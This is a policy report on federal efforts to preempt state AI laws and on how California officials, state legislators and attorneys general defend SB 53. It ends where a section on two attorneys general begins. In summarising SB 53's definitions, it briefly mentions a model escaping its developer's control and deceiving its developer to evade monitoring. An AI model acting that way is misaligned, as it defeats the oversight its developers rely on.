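# How state officials have defended SB 53 and other state AI laws against federal preemption

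## The federal attempts to override state AI laws

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It became an issue for artificial intelligence because American states have passed AI laws while Congress has not passed a general one. Since May 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and President Donald Trump have tried to stop or override the state laws in five ways: a moratorium on enforcing them, a provision for the annual defense bill, an executive order, a set of recommendations to Congress, and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices deceptive business practices. As of December 2026, none of these efforts had led to a federal statute.

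State officials of both parties have resisted federal preemption. Some are defending a particular law, especially SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it requires companies training the most advanced AI models to publish their safety plans. Many officials are defending the broader power of states to regulate AI at all. Officials often hold both positions, but a governor can oppose preemption and still dislike California's law.

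### How preemption works

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it. In express preemption, the statute itself forbids states to enforce their own laws on some subject. Without such a provision, a court can still find preemption implied, usually because a company cannot obey both laws or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

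Implied preemption requires a federal law that the state law conflicts with. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so federal lawyers arguing implied preemption have to find a conflict with older laws that don't mention AI. The FTC tried this in July 2026.

A federal rule can also be a floor or a ceiling for state rules. If Congress required AI developers to report serious accidents within ten days, a floor would let a state require reports within three days, while a ceiling would preempt that stricter rule. Many preemption bills also contain a savings clause, which lists the state laws that would remain in force. Much of the dispute over AI preemption has been about the wording of these lists.

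Congress can preempt state law. A federal agency can do so only with power that Congress has given it, and the Supreme Court has become stricter about how clearly Congress must grant that power. *Federal Takeover of AI Governance*, by lawyers at the firm Mintz, cites *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Court required "clear statutory authorization" before an agency decided an issue of major national significance. A president acting alone cannot preempt a state AI law. An executive order instructs the president's own officials, and a state legislature is free to ignore it, though the state may then face a lawsuit or lose federal money.

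### The moratorium of 2025

House Republicans made the first attempt in May 2025, when they included a moratorium on state AI laws in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill. They probably chose this bill because it went through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a measure by simple majority. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, noted in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that this would protect the moratorium from a filibuster.

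The text that reached the House floor, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". Under this very broad express preemption, states could still have passed AI laws, but could not have enforced them or existing ones until the mid-2030s. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, House members added the interstate commerce phrase and an exemption for state laws with criminal penalties shortly before the vote. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214.

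Senate rules confine reconciliation bills to budgetary matters, and even a supporter of the moratorium, Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, told Fortune (2025) that he was unsure the House version could get through. The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, therefore tied the moratorium to federal funding in the text it released on June 5. A state that wanted money from BEAD, the federal broadband grant program, would have to hold off enforcing its AI laws for ten years.

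Cruz and other supporters answered that the condition was voluntary and covered only $500 million in new money. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that it could reach all $42.45 billion in the program. On her reading, the Commerce Department could take back money it had already committed to the states and attach the AI condition when it committed the money again. A state would then have to weigh its entire broadband grant, rather than a share of the $500 million. Tech Policy Press set out both readings and noted that the drafters could have limited the condition to the new money with a simple cross-reference, which looks like the decisive point against Cruz's reading. A later revision removed most of the ambiguity, though the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thought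 the new wording still left some doubt.

On the last weekend of June, Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had objected that the moratorium would undercut state laws on children's safety and privacy. They cut the term from ten years to five and added savings clauses for children's online safety, unfair or deceptive practices, and the protection of a person's name and likeness. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told CIO Dive that the savings clauses were "meaningless" because the text still blocked any state law that put an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems. Branch's view that "every" consumer law would fall is probably too strong, since a court might have read the burden test narrowly. But a court could still have blocked a child safety law for burdening AI too much, even if the law was in a protected category.

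Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, 2025, as Neenan (2025) reported for the trade news site Broadband Breakfast. The budget bill became law three days later without any limit on state AI laws.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike this text after the compromise had collapsed, but the vote did not commit senators to leaving state AI laws in place permanently. Republican leaders were attempting preemption again by November.

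### The argument for one national rule

A business coalition set out the supporters' argument in a June 9, 2025 letter to the Senate, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) published. The national signatories were mostly from outside the technology industry and included wholesalers, meat producers and independent oil companies. Many state and local chambers of commerce also signed, so the letter largely represents businesses that would use AI.

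Their main complaint was the "patchwork", the critics' word for AI rules that differ from state to state. A company operating in many states has to learn each set of rules and prove that it follows them, which large firms can do more easily than small ones. The coalition cited a Chamber survey in which a quarter of small business owners said they were avoiding AI tools over "legal or compliance issues", and counted more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in state and local government that year.

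Neither number shows much about the cost of state AI laws. The survey answer covers all kinds of legal worries. Most bills never become law, and Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that nearly 100 state AI laws were in force at the time.

The coalition's other argument is harder to answer. Companies like to sell one product nationwide, so they tend to build it to satisfy the strictest state, and people in a state that chose not to regulate get a product shaped by another state's legislature. In Moreno's words, "AI doesn't understand state borders". The argument applies most strongly to laws on how developers build and test their models, such as SB 53, because a developer does not train a separate model for California. It applies much less to a law on how insurers in one state may use AI, or on what a state's own agencies may buy.

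But the argument supports a national rule, and the moratorium contained none. The coalition answered that a pause would give Congress time to write targeted rules "as necessary". Opponents had to decide how much they trusted Congress to do that within ten years.

### The defense bill

Republican leaders next looked to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill to which legislators often attach unrelated measures. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters on November 17, 2025 that they were seeking support for preemption language in the bill, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On social media the next evening, Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes. He wrote that China would otherwise catch up, and that Congress could put the standard in the NDAA or pass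 a separate bill.

Scalise had not released a text by then, so outsiders could not tell whether the proposal was the old moratorium or a real federal standard. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called it "a poison pill", meaning a provision that could cause the whole bill to fail. House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final text, which Mintz attributes to concerns in both parties.

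### The executive order of December 2025

After failing twice in Congress, the administration turned to the president's existing powers. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directs federal officials to act against state AI laws in several ways, but does not itself preempt any of them.

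Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The task force could argue that existing federal regulations preempt a state law. It could also argue that the law violates the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not acted.

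The executive order also used federal funding to pressure states. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose access to BEAD's non-deployment funds, the part of the program's money that does not go into building networks. Other agencies were to consider making their discretionary grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws. The BEAD penalty applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which could limit it considerably because Congress sets the terms on which states receive federal money.

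Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. He told the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws, and two White House advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft could not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), a state's own purchase and use of AI, or other topics to be determined.

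The order's text exempts these subjects only from the legislative recommendation, though people often describe them as exempt from the whole order. The sections on lawsuits and grants do not protect child safety laws, but the White House has said that it would not target state laws protecting children and consumers.

A leaked draft of the order named SB 53, but the signed version names only a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. SB 53 could still be a target, because Trump also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 is largely a disclosure law.

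Six months later the order had done little to hold the states back. In mid-June, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, found no sign that the administration had withheld money from any state. A policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the AP that state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before. The Justice Department had gone to court over Colorado's law, although the AP mistakenly reported no sign of a court case. Colorado replaced the law in May before any judge ruled.

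### The framework and the FTC's theory

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its legislative framework, which asked Congress to preempt state AI laws inconsistent with the administration's approach and to pass federal protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. The framework was a recommendation without legal force, and Congress was slow to act on it. In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed preempting state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senior members of both parties criticized the draft harshly. In July, its sponsors introduced a narrower bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

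On July 1, 2026, more than three months after the deadline in Trump's order, the FTC's commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Fentonmiller (2026) describes the FTC's theory in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, a critical essay. The theory is that customers expect the most accurate answers available because AI companies market their products as helpful. A developer that steers its model toward some other goal without telling customers is therefore probably deceiving them, which the FTC Act forbids. If a state law requires that steering, the developer cannot obey both the state law and the FTC Act, so the state law is, in the FTC's words, "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

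Critics objected to almost every step. Fentonmiller argued that the FTC had not identified a single false advertisement or deceived customer, and that it had ignored Supreme Court decisions giving new media full First Amendment protection. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that it has no authority to preempt state law.

The theory concerns *undisclosed* steering, as PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) explains. A developer that changed its model to satisfy a state law and told its customers would therefore seem to obey both laws, leaving no conflict to justify preemption. Even if a court accepted the theory, it would be hard to apply to SB 53, which requires developers to publish documents and does not regulate what their models may answer.

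### The position in December 2026

The FTC's comment period closed on July 31. When Broadband Breakfast reviewed the dispute on November 29 in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the statement was still a proposal, and neither the FTC's theory nor the task force had produced a court ruling on preemption.

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the November 2026 elections, as NPR reported in *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), and they take over in January 2027. That makes another moratorium like the 2025 proposal unlikely, but Congress could still preempt state laws in other ways. On November 19, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed rewriting the bill as a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. Someone would then have to decide which state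 laws count as more protective. Trump, who has asked for a single national standard since the NDAA fight, could veto a bill that leaves stricter state rules in place, and Democrats would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

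## How Wiener and Newsom defend SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53, and Governor Newsom signed it. Both defend the law against federal preemption, but Newsom would accept a strong enough national standard in its place, while Wiener wants states to stay free to go further. The state Senate gave the bill its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it a year after vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53.

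### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning toward that total. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

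The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. To meet the definition, the incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Other state laws cover biased hiring software and chatbots that harm children.

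A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. The developer must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

Before releasing a new frontier model, every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

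Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. The theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

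Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking that fine.

The whistleblower rules are in a separate chapter of the Labor Code. They protect only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower statute still protects other staff. A frontier developer may not punish covered employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Employees can sue, and once they show that their reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and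 convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### Do the companies grade their own homework?

Critics of SB 53 say that it lets developers regulate themselves, and this is largely right. A developer picks its own risk thresholds and runs its own tests. It has to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to hire any.

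SB 53 makes a developer's promises enforceable. A large developer violates the law if it departs from its published framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. Before 2026, no such law prevented a company from quietly dropping a voluntary safety commitment. But a developer that published a weak framework and followed it would probably avoid penalties.

SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, addressed this gap. The original bill would have had state-approved private organizations assess AI models, and would have given developers that earned certification some protection in lawsuits. Participation was voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could have declined.

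In an early dispute over compliance, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said the release lacked safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had promised. A vague framework is harder to enforce than a precise one, so companies have a reason to write vaguely.

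Outsiders can read the frameworks and transparency reports, but little else about how the law is working. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first anonymized annual reports on incidents and whistleblowing are not due until 2027.

### How SB 53 makes room for federal rules

SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true even without that sentence. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Each year, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the act's main definitions, following federal definitions where they fit the act's purposes.

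The most practical concession, on incident reports, lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated federal standard, California then treats it as complying with the state's incident-reporting rules for as long as it follows that standard. The developer need not send the state a separate report unless the federal standard requires one.

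A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal standard also violates SB 53. For example, if a federal agency issued voluntary guidance to report incidents within a week, a developer that had chosen to follow it in California could face a state penalty for missing the deadline, even though the guidance alone would not be binding. If the federal standard later became too weak, the office would have to withdraw the designation.

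In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI. SB 53 allows much less. It lets developers follow a federal standard in place of California's only for incident reporting, and the state must choose a standard about as strict as its own. OpenAI's preference for one set of federal rules is reasonable, but Congress had written none for frontier AI, and Wiener had little faith that it would.

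SB 53 also overrides local law by barring California's cities and counties from applying rules adopted since the start of 2025 that deal specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Its supporters are therefore defending a law that sets a single statewide rule against a single national one. This isn't a legal contradiction, because cities get their powers from the state, whereas states don't get theirs from Congress. Still, the Legislature evidently saw some force in the complaint about a patchwork of laws when it applied to local rules.

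### Newsom's signing message

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) told the state Senate that California could offer a blueprint for AI policy, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework". If the federal government adopted standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", he wrote, California would need to align its rules with them so that businesses did not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements". He asked the Legislature to do this "while maintaining the high bar established by SB 53".

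In his message, Newsom accepts that overlapping rules are a real cost to business, that AI safety oversight involves joint work with the federal government, and that California should adjust if Congress sets adequate rules. He defends SB 53 mainly as a law for the time being, and his concessions suggest that he does not think states should always set their own AI rules.

But Newsom did not promise to repeal anything. "Alignment" could mean as little as accepting a federal form in place of a state one. He made SB 53's protections the minimum that a federal law must meet, and he gave California's legislators the job of monitoring Washington. A moratorium would fail his test because it would remove protections without replacing them.

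His condition has no legal force, though. If Congress passed a weak law and barred states from exceeding its requirements, that law would preempt SB 53 whatever California officials thought of it.

Newsom also argues that the law is good for the industry. His press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), noted that 32 of the top 50 AI companies are in the state. That figure is weak evidence of how SB 53 affects the industry, because the law had not yet taken effect. The act itself contains a better argument. The Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law adds less work for them than people might expect from regulation.

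### Wiener's case against preemption

Wiener mainly argues that Congress should not block states from regulating AI while declining to regulate it itself. Congress can constitutionally preempt state rules without replacing them, as it did in 1998 when it barred new state taxes on internet access without creating a federal one. Wiener's argument would therefore be wrong as a claim about constitutional law, but it is much stronger as a claim about what Congress ought to do, and it answers the business coalition that wanted a pause first and federal rules "as necessary".

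He also objected that the 2025 moratorium was broad enough to cover state laws against deepfakes. That was true of deepfake laws enforced through civil lawsuits, but less true of criminal ones after the House exempted laws with criminal penalties.

Wiener has said that SB 53 would make a good national standard, but not the only one. He and Newsom differ on this. A federal law identical to SB 53 would meet the terms of Newsom's signing message, but Wiener would still object if it stopped California from passing a stricter law later.

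In December 2025 Wiener led a letter from 20 California lawmakers opposing federal preemption. After Trump issued his executive order that month, Wiener promised to go to court against any attempt to enforce it. He would start in a good position because the government would need a legal basis beyond the order itself.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, argues that state laws on AI development may be unconstitutional under the dormant Commerce Clause because they burden a national market. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer lends some support to this argument because it doesn't require the company to be located in California or do business there.

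But the Supreme Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of the affected farms were in other states, holding that large effects outside a state are not enough to invalidate its law. SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike, so a challenger would probably have to show that its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. That looks difficult because the law mostly requires companies to publish and send documents. The challenger's best reply might be that the pork law applied only to meat sold in California, whereas SB 53 has no such limit.

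Wiener can soon make his case in Congress. San Francisco voters elected him in November 2026 to the House seat that Nancy Pelosi is leaving (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026).

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

One of the bills Wiener would face would decide the future of SB 53, his own law. It began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The draft included a three-year freeze on state laws. It ran to 269 pages and also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its section on frontier models required safety disclosures and third-party audits and barred retaliation against whistleblowers. LawAI, a legal research institute, likened the draft's transparency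 and incident-reporting rules to SB 53's.

On July 23 the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026, H.R. 9925), which covers only frontier models. It preempts state law on fewer subjects than the draft did, and Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, welcomed the "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But the bill also drops the draft's three-year limit and its section on whistleblowers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that without an end date the bill would be "permanently tying the hands of states".

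Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning their disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they manage it, or their reporting of incidents to governments. States keep their generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, government purchasing rules, and most of their power over businesses that merely use AI.

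The bill does not define "new", and SB 53 has been in force since January. If the word means obligations created after the federal act passes, all of SB 53 survives and California loses only the power to add to it in these areas. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes the bill as taking precedence over "new state laws", which fits that reading. Trahan's office suggests the opposite in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes the clause as aimed at state frontier laws and names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples. A court would give more weight to the statute's words than to a sponsor's summary, so California would have a serious argument that SB 53 survives. The sponsors could resolve the ambiguity by adding a date.

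On November 19 Trahan proposed turning the bill into a floor. The same day, Sara Jacobs of California and two House colleagues announced a separate outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The table compares Trahan's floor with the FRONTIER Act, and follows the summary in treating the act as applying to existing laws.

| Part of SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, applied to existing laws | Federal floor |
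|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Falls; a similar federal duty replaces it | Stands where it is stricter |
| Transparency reports | Risk summaries fall; routine facts, such as the languages a model supports, may stay | Stand where they require more |
| Internal-use summaries sent to the state | Fall | Stand if they add to federal reporting |
| Incident reports by developers | Fall | Stand where the deadline or definition is stricter |
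| Ban on false statements about risk | Probably falls; general fraud law stays | Stands where it is stricter |
| Whistleblower protection | Probably stands | Stands |
| State penalties | Fall with the duties they enforce | Stand with the duties they enforce |
| Planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster | Stands | Stands |

### Whistleblowers and the gaps in the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers disclosures and incident reporting "by a developer" and does not mention whistleblowers. An engineer who goes to the attorney general against the company's wishes is not acting on the developer's behalf, so the better reading is that California can still forbid the company to fire that engineer.

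A developer could argue that a ban on retaliation is still an obligation "with respect to" risk transparency. The bill's savings clause would not clearly save the ban, because the clause protects general laws that do not target AI developers, and SB 53's whistleblower chapter applies specifically to them. The developer's argument stretches the text, but it is stronger against SB 53's internal reporting channel, which requires large developers to give an anonymous whistleblower monthly updates on the developer's investigation. Those updates could count as a developer's disclosure about how it manages catastrophic risk.

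Even if the chapter stands, it would be less useful. It protects employees who report either a serious danger or a violation of SB 53, and with most of SB 53's duties gone, there would be few violations to report. Employees who report a danger would still be protected. California's general whistleblower statute would also remain, and it applies to employers of all kinds and covers reports of violations of federal as well as state law.

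Preemption could also leave large developers with no framework requirement in effect for up to a year. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it could preempt SB 53 on enactment, but the federal bill gives these developers a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and commission their first audits.

In other respects the federal bill is stronger than California's law. It would require annual independent audits and, for the largest developers, continuing assessment by a federally licensed outside organization. It would count the theft of model weights as an incident even if nobody is hurt. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Penalties for breaking the transparency rules could reach $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general, including California's, could opt in to enforce them.

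Whether the federal bill would "maintain or exceed" SB 53's protections, as Newsom asks, depends largely on SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which has no equivalent in the bill. If that chapter stayed in force alongside the federal law, Newsom could plausibly accept the combination. Wiener's objection would still apply, because California could not set stricter rules on disclosure, audits or incident reports.

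A floor would meet that objection. It would also matter for companies that the two laws classify differently. For example, a frontier developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI development spending over three years is large under California's law but not under the FRONTIER Act, whose threshold includes at least $1 billion of such spending over three years. If the act displaced SB 53, this company would no longer have to publish a safety framework, but under a floor California could still require one.

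How much of SB 53 survived under a floor would depend largely on whether it was compared with the FRONTIER Act as a whole or provision by provision. The FRONTIER Act is arguably more protective overall, so under the first test a developer could claim that SB 53 no longer qualified to stand. A provision-by-provision test would keep SB 53's whistleblower chapter and any stricter deadlines, which would suit California much better.

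## The letters from state legislators and attorneys general

Most of the state officials who have fought preemption had no role in SB 53. Since May 2025, hundreds of state legislators and a majority of the states' attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, have signed joint letters to Congress opposing preemption. Until September 2026, these letters dealt mostly with chatbots, scams and deepfakes, and hardly at all with catastrophic risk. This focus matters for SB 53 because Congress could leave every child safety law in place and still preempt California's law on frontier models.

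### The legislators' case

On June 3, 2025, while the Senate was considering the moratorium, 260 legislators from all 50 states sent Congress a letter asking it to drop the measure. Brandon Guffey, a Republican in South Carolina's House, and Liz Larson, the Democratic minority leader of South Dakota's Senate, led the letter. The advocacy groups Transparency Coalition, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Encode, Common Sense and ARI organized it, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*.

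The legislators wrote that they often heard from constituents about online harms and that states could respond faster than Congress. In passages that appear in StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation*, they pointed to laws states had already passed to protect patients and artists and to govern state agencies' AI purchases. They also reminded Congress of "the long absence of federal action" on privacy and social media. This was a good reply to the business coalition's request for a pause, because Congress had already had many years to write rules for social media.

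Their point about speed supports letting states go first, but it is a weaker reason to keep 50 sets of rules once Congress has caught up. One of the organizers, ARI president Brad Carson, more or less conceded this. He said there was room to debate preempting "a targeted set of state AI laws" if Congress passed a federal framework at the same time, according to MacKenzie in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. Carson objected that the moratorium was too broad and came with no framework. Laws on frontier models would be obvious candidates for a targeted set, so his concession bears on SB 53 more than on most state AI laws.

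The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents every state legislature, also opposed the moratorium. Its opposition is useful evidence because advocacy groups did not choose its members.

### What the party counts show

ARI organized two more letters from legislators, one in November 2025 against putting preemption in the defense bill and one in June 2026 against the draft Great American AI Act. The table gives the published party breakdowns.

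| Letter | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | States | Republican share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 129 | 130 | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| November 2025 | 176 | 103 | 1 | 43 | 37% |
| June 2026 | 104 | 98 | 1 | 42 | 48% |

The November figures add up to 280, but MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* gives a total of more than 290. Even if the ten or so missing signers were all Republicans, Republicans would have made up only about 39 percent of all signers.

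The Republican share of signers fell between June and November because 27 fewer Republicans signed and 47 more Democrats did, with the increase in Democrats having the slightly larger effect. Some Republicans may have been following Trump, who had demanded a single federal standard less than a week before the November letter. In June 2026 almost as many Republicans signed as in November, but the number of Democrats fell by 72, and the Republican share recovered to nearly half. The share therefore depends heavily on how many Democrats the organizers recruited.

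The signers are not a representative sample of state legislators. Fewer than 4 percent of the roughly 7,400 state legislators signed any one letter. In June 2026, 28 of the 203 signers were from Vermont, one was from California, and none were from Texas or Florida, according to the signature pages published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reported that only 51 of the 203 had also signed a year earlier.

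The letters do show that a fair number of Republicans would publicly oppose Trump's position. In March 2026, 51 Republican legislators wrote to Trump after reports that the White House had opposed Republican-backed AI bills in Utah and Florida. Rocco's *50+ GOP Lawmakers Urge Trump to Allow States to Lead* describes them as worried about attempts to stop bills on "risks at leading AI companies", which sounds closer to SB 53's subject. But the specific issues they raised were again deepfakes, disclosure when people are talking to an AI, and data centers.

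### The June 2026 letter and the missing framework

State senators Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the letter of June 16, 2026. The signers objected that the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections".

This claim was wrong about frontier safety, because the draft had its own rules for frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was broad enough to make the bill "net-negative as written".

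But the legislators gave other examples: laws about training on copyrighted works or child abuse material, about models that discriminate against workers or homebuyers, and about consumer privacy. The draft's frontier rules would have replaced none of these laws, so the legislators' objection was reasonable on these subjects. They named no frontier safety law. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, signed the letter, but Wiener did not.

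### The attorneys general in 2025

In May 2025, before the House voted on the moratorium, about 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress and called the measure "sweeping and wholly destructive". The National Association of Attorneys General sent a second joint letter on November 25, during the fight over the defense bill.

Sources disagree on how many attorneys general signed the second letter. A Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2025) gave the number as 35 states and the District of Columbia, while Connecticut's attorney general counted 37 signers, according to MLex's *State AI law ban would put US behind, AGs tell Congress* (2025). The National Association of Attorneys General lists 36, from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Without the territories, the signers are 22 Democrats and 11 Republicans, which matches the count in Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in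 Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*. One name is in slight doubt because a second page from the association (2025) has Nebraska's postal code where the list has Nevada. Nebraska's attorney general is a Republican and Nevada's is a Democrat.

The attorneys general began with harms people were already suffering. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) quotes them on scams, "delusional generative AI outputs" that endanger mental health, and AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways". They then cited the laws states had passed in response. NAAG's summary lists laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, deception of voters and consumers, rent-setting algorithms, spam calls and texts, disclosure of AI use, and the use of a person's identity in endorsements. Twenty states also have comprehensive privacy laws, most of which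 let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions.

Attorneys general also have a practical reason to think that states notice new problems early. As National Law Review noted in an account of a later letter, state offices are often the first to receive consumers' complaints. Someone whose father has sent money to a scammer using a cloned voice, for example, is more likely to call the state's consumer hotline than a senator. The attorneys general concluded that a moratorium would stop states from acting on such complaints while Congress set no rules of its own. They offered to work with Congress on "a substantive effort" instead.

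This is a convincing case against a blanket ban, but a much weaker one against narrower preemption. Every law in NAAG's summary concerns how people use AI or how companies treat consumers, and none covers the testing of frontier models. Congress could exempt nearly all of these laws from preemption, and the FRONTIER Act's savings clause already covers many. A federal law could therefore end SB 53 and still give attorneys general most of what the November letter asked for.

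Letitia James, New York's attorney general and one of the letter's leaders, argued more broadly that "every state should be able to enact and enforce its own AI regulations." That principle implies that SB 53 should stand regardless of its merits.

### Bonta and Weiser

Two Democratic attorneys general also wrote letters of their own, and they wanted quite different things from Congress.

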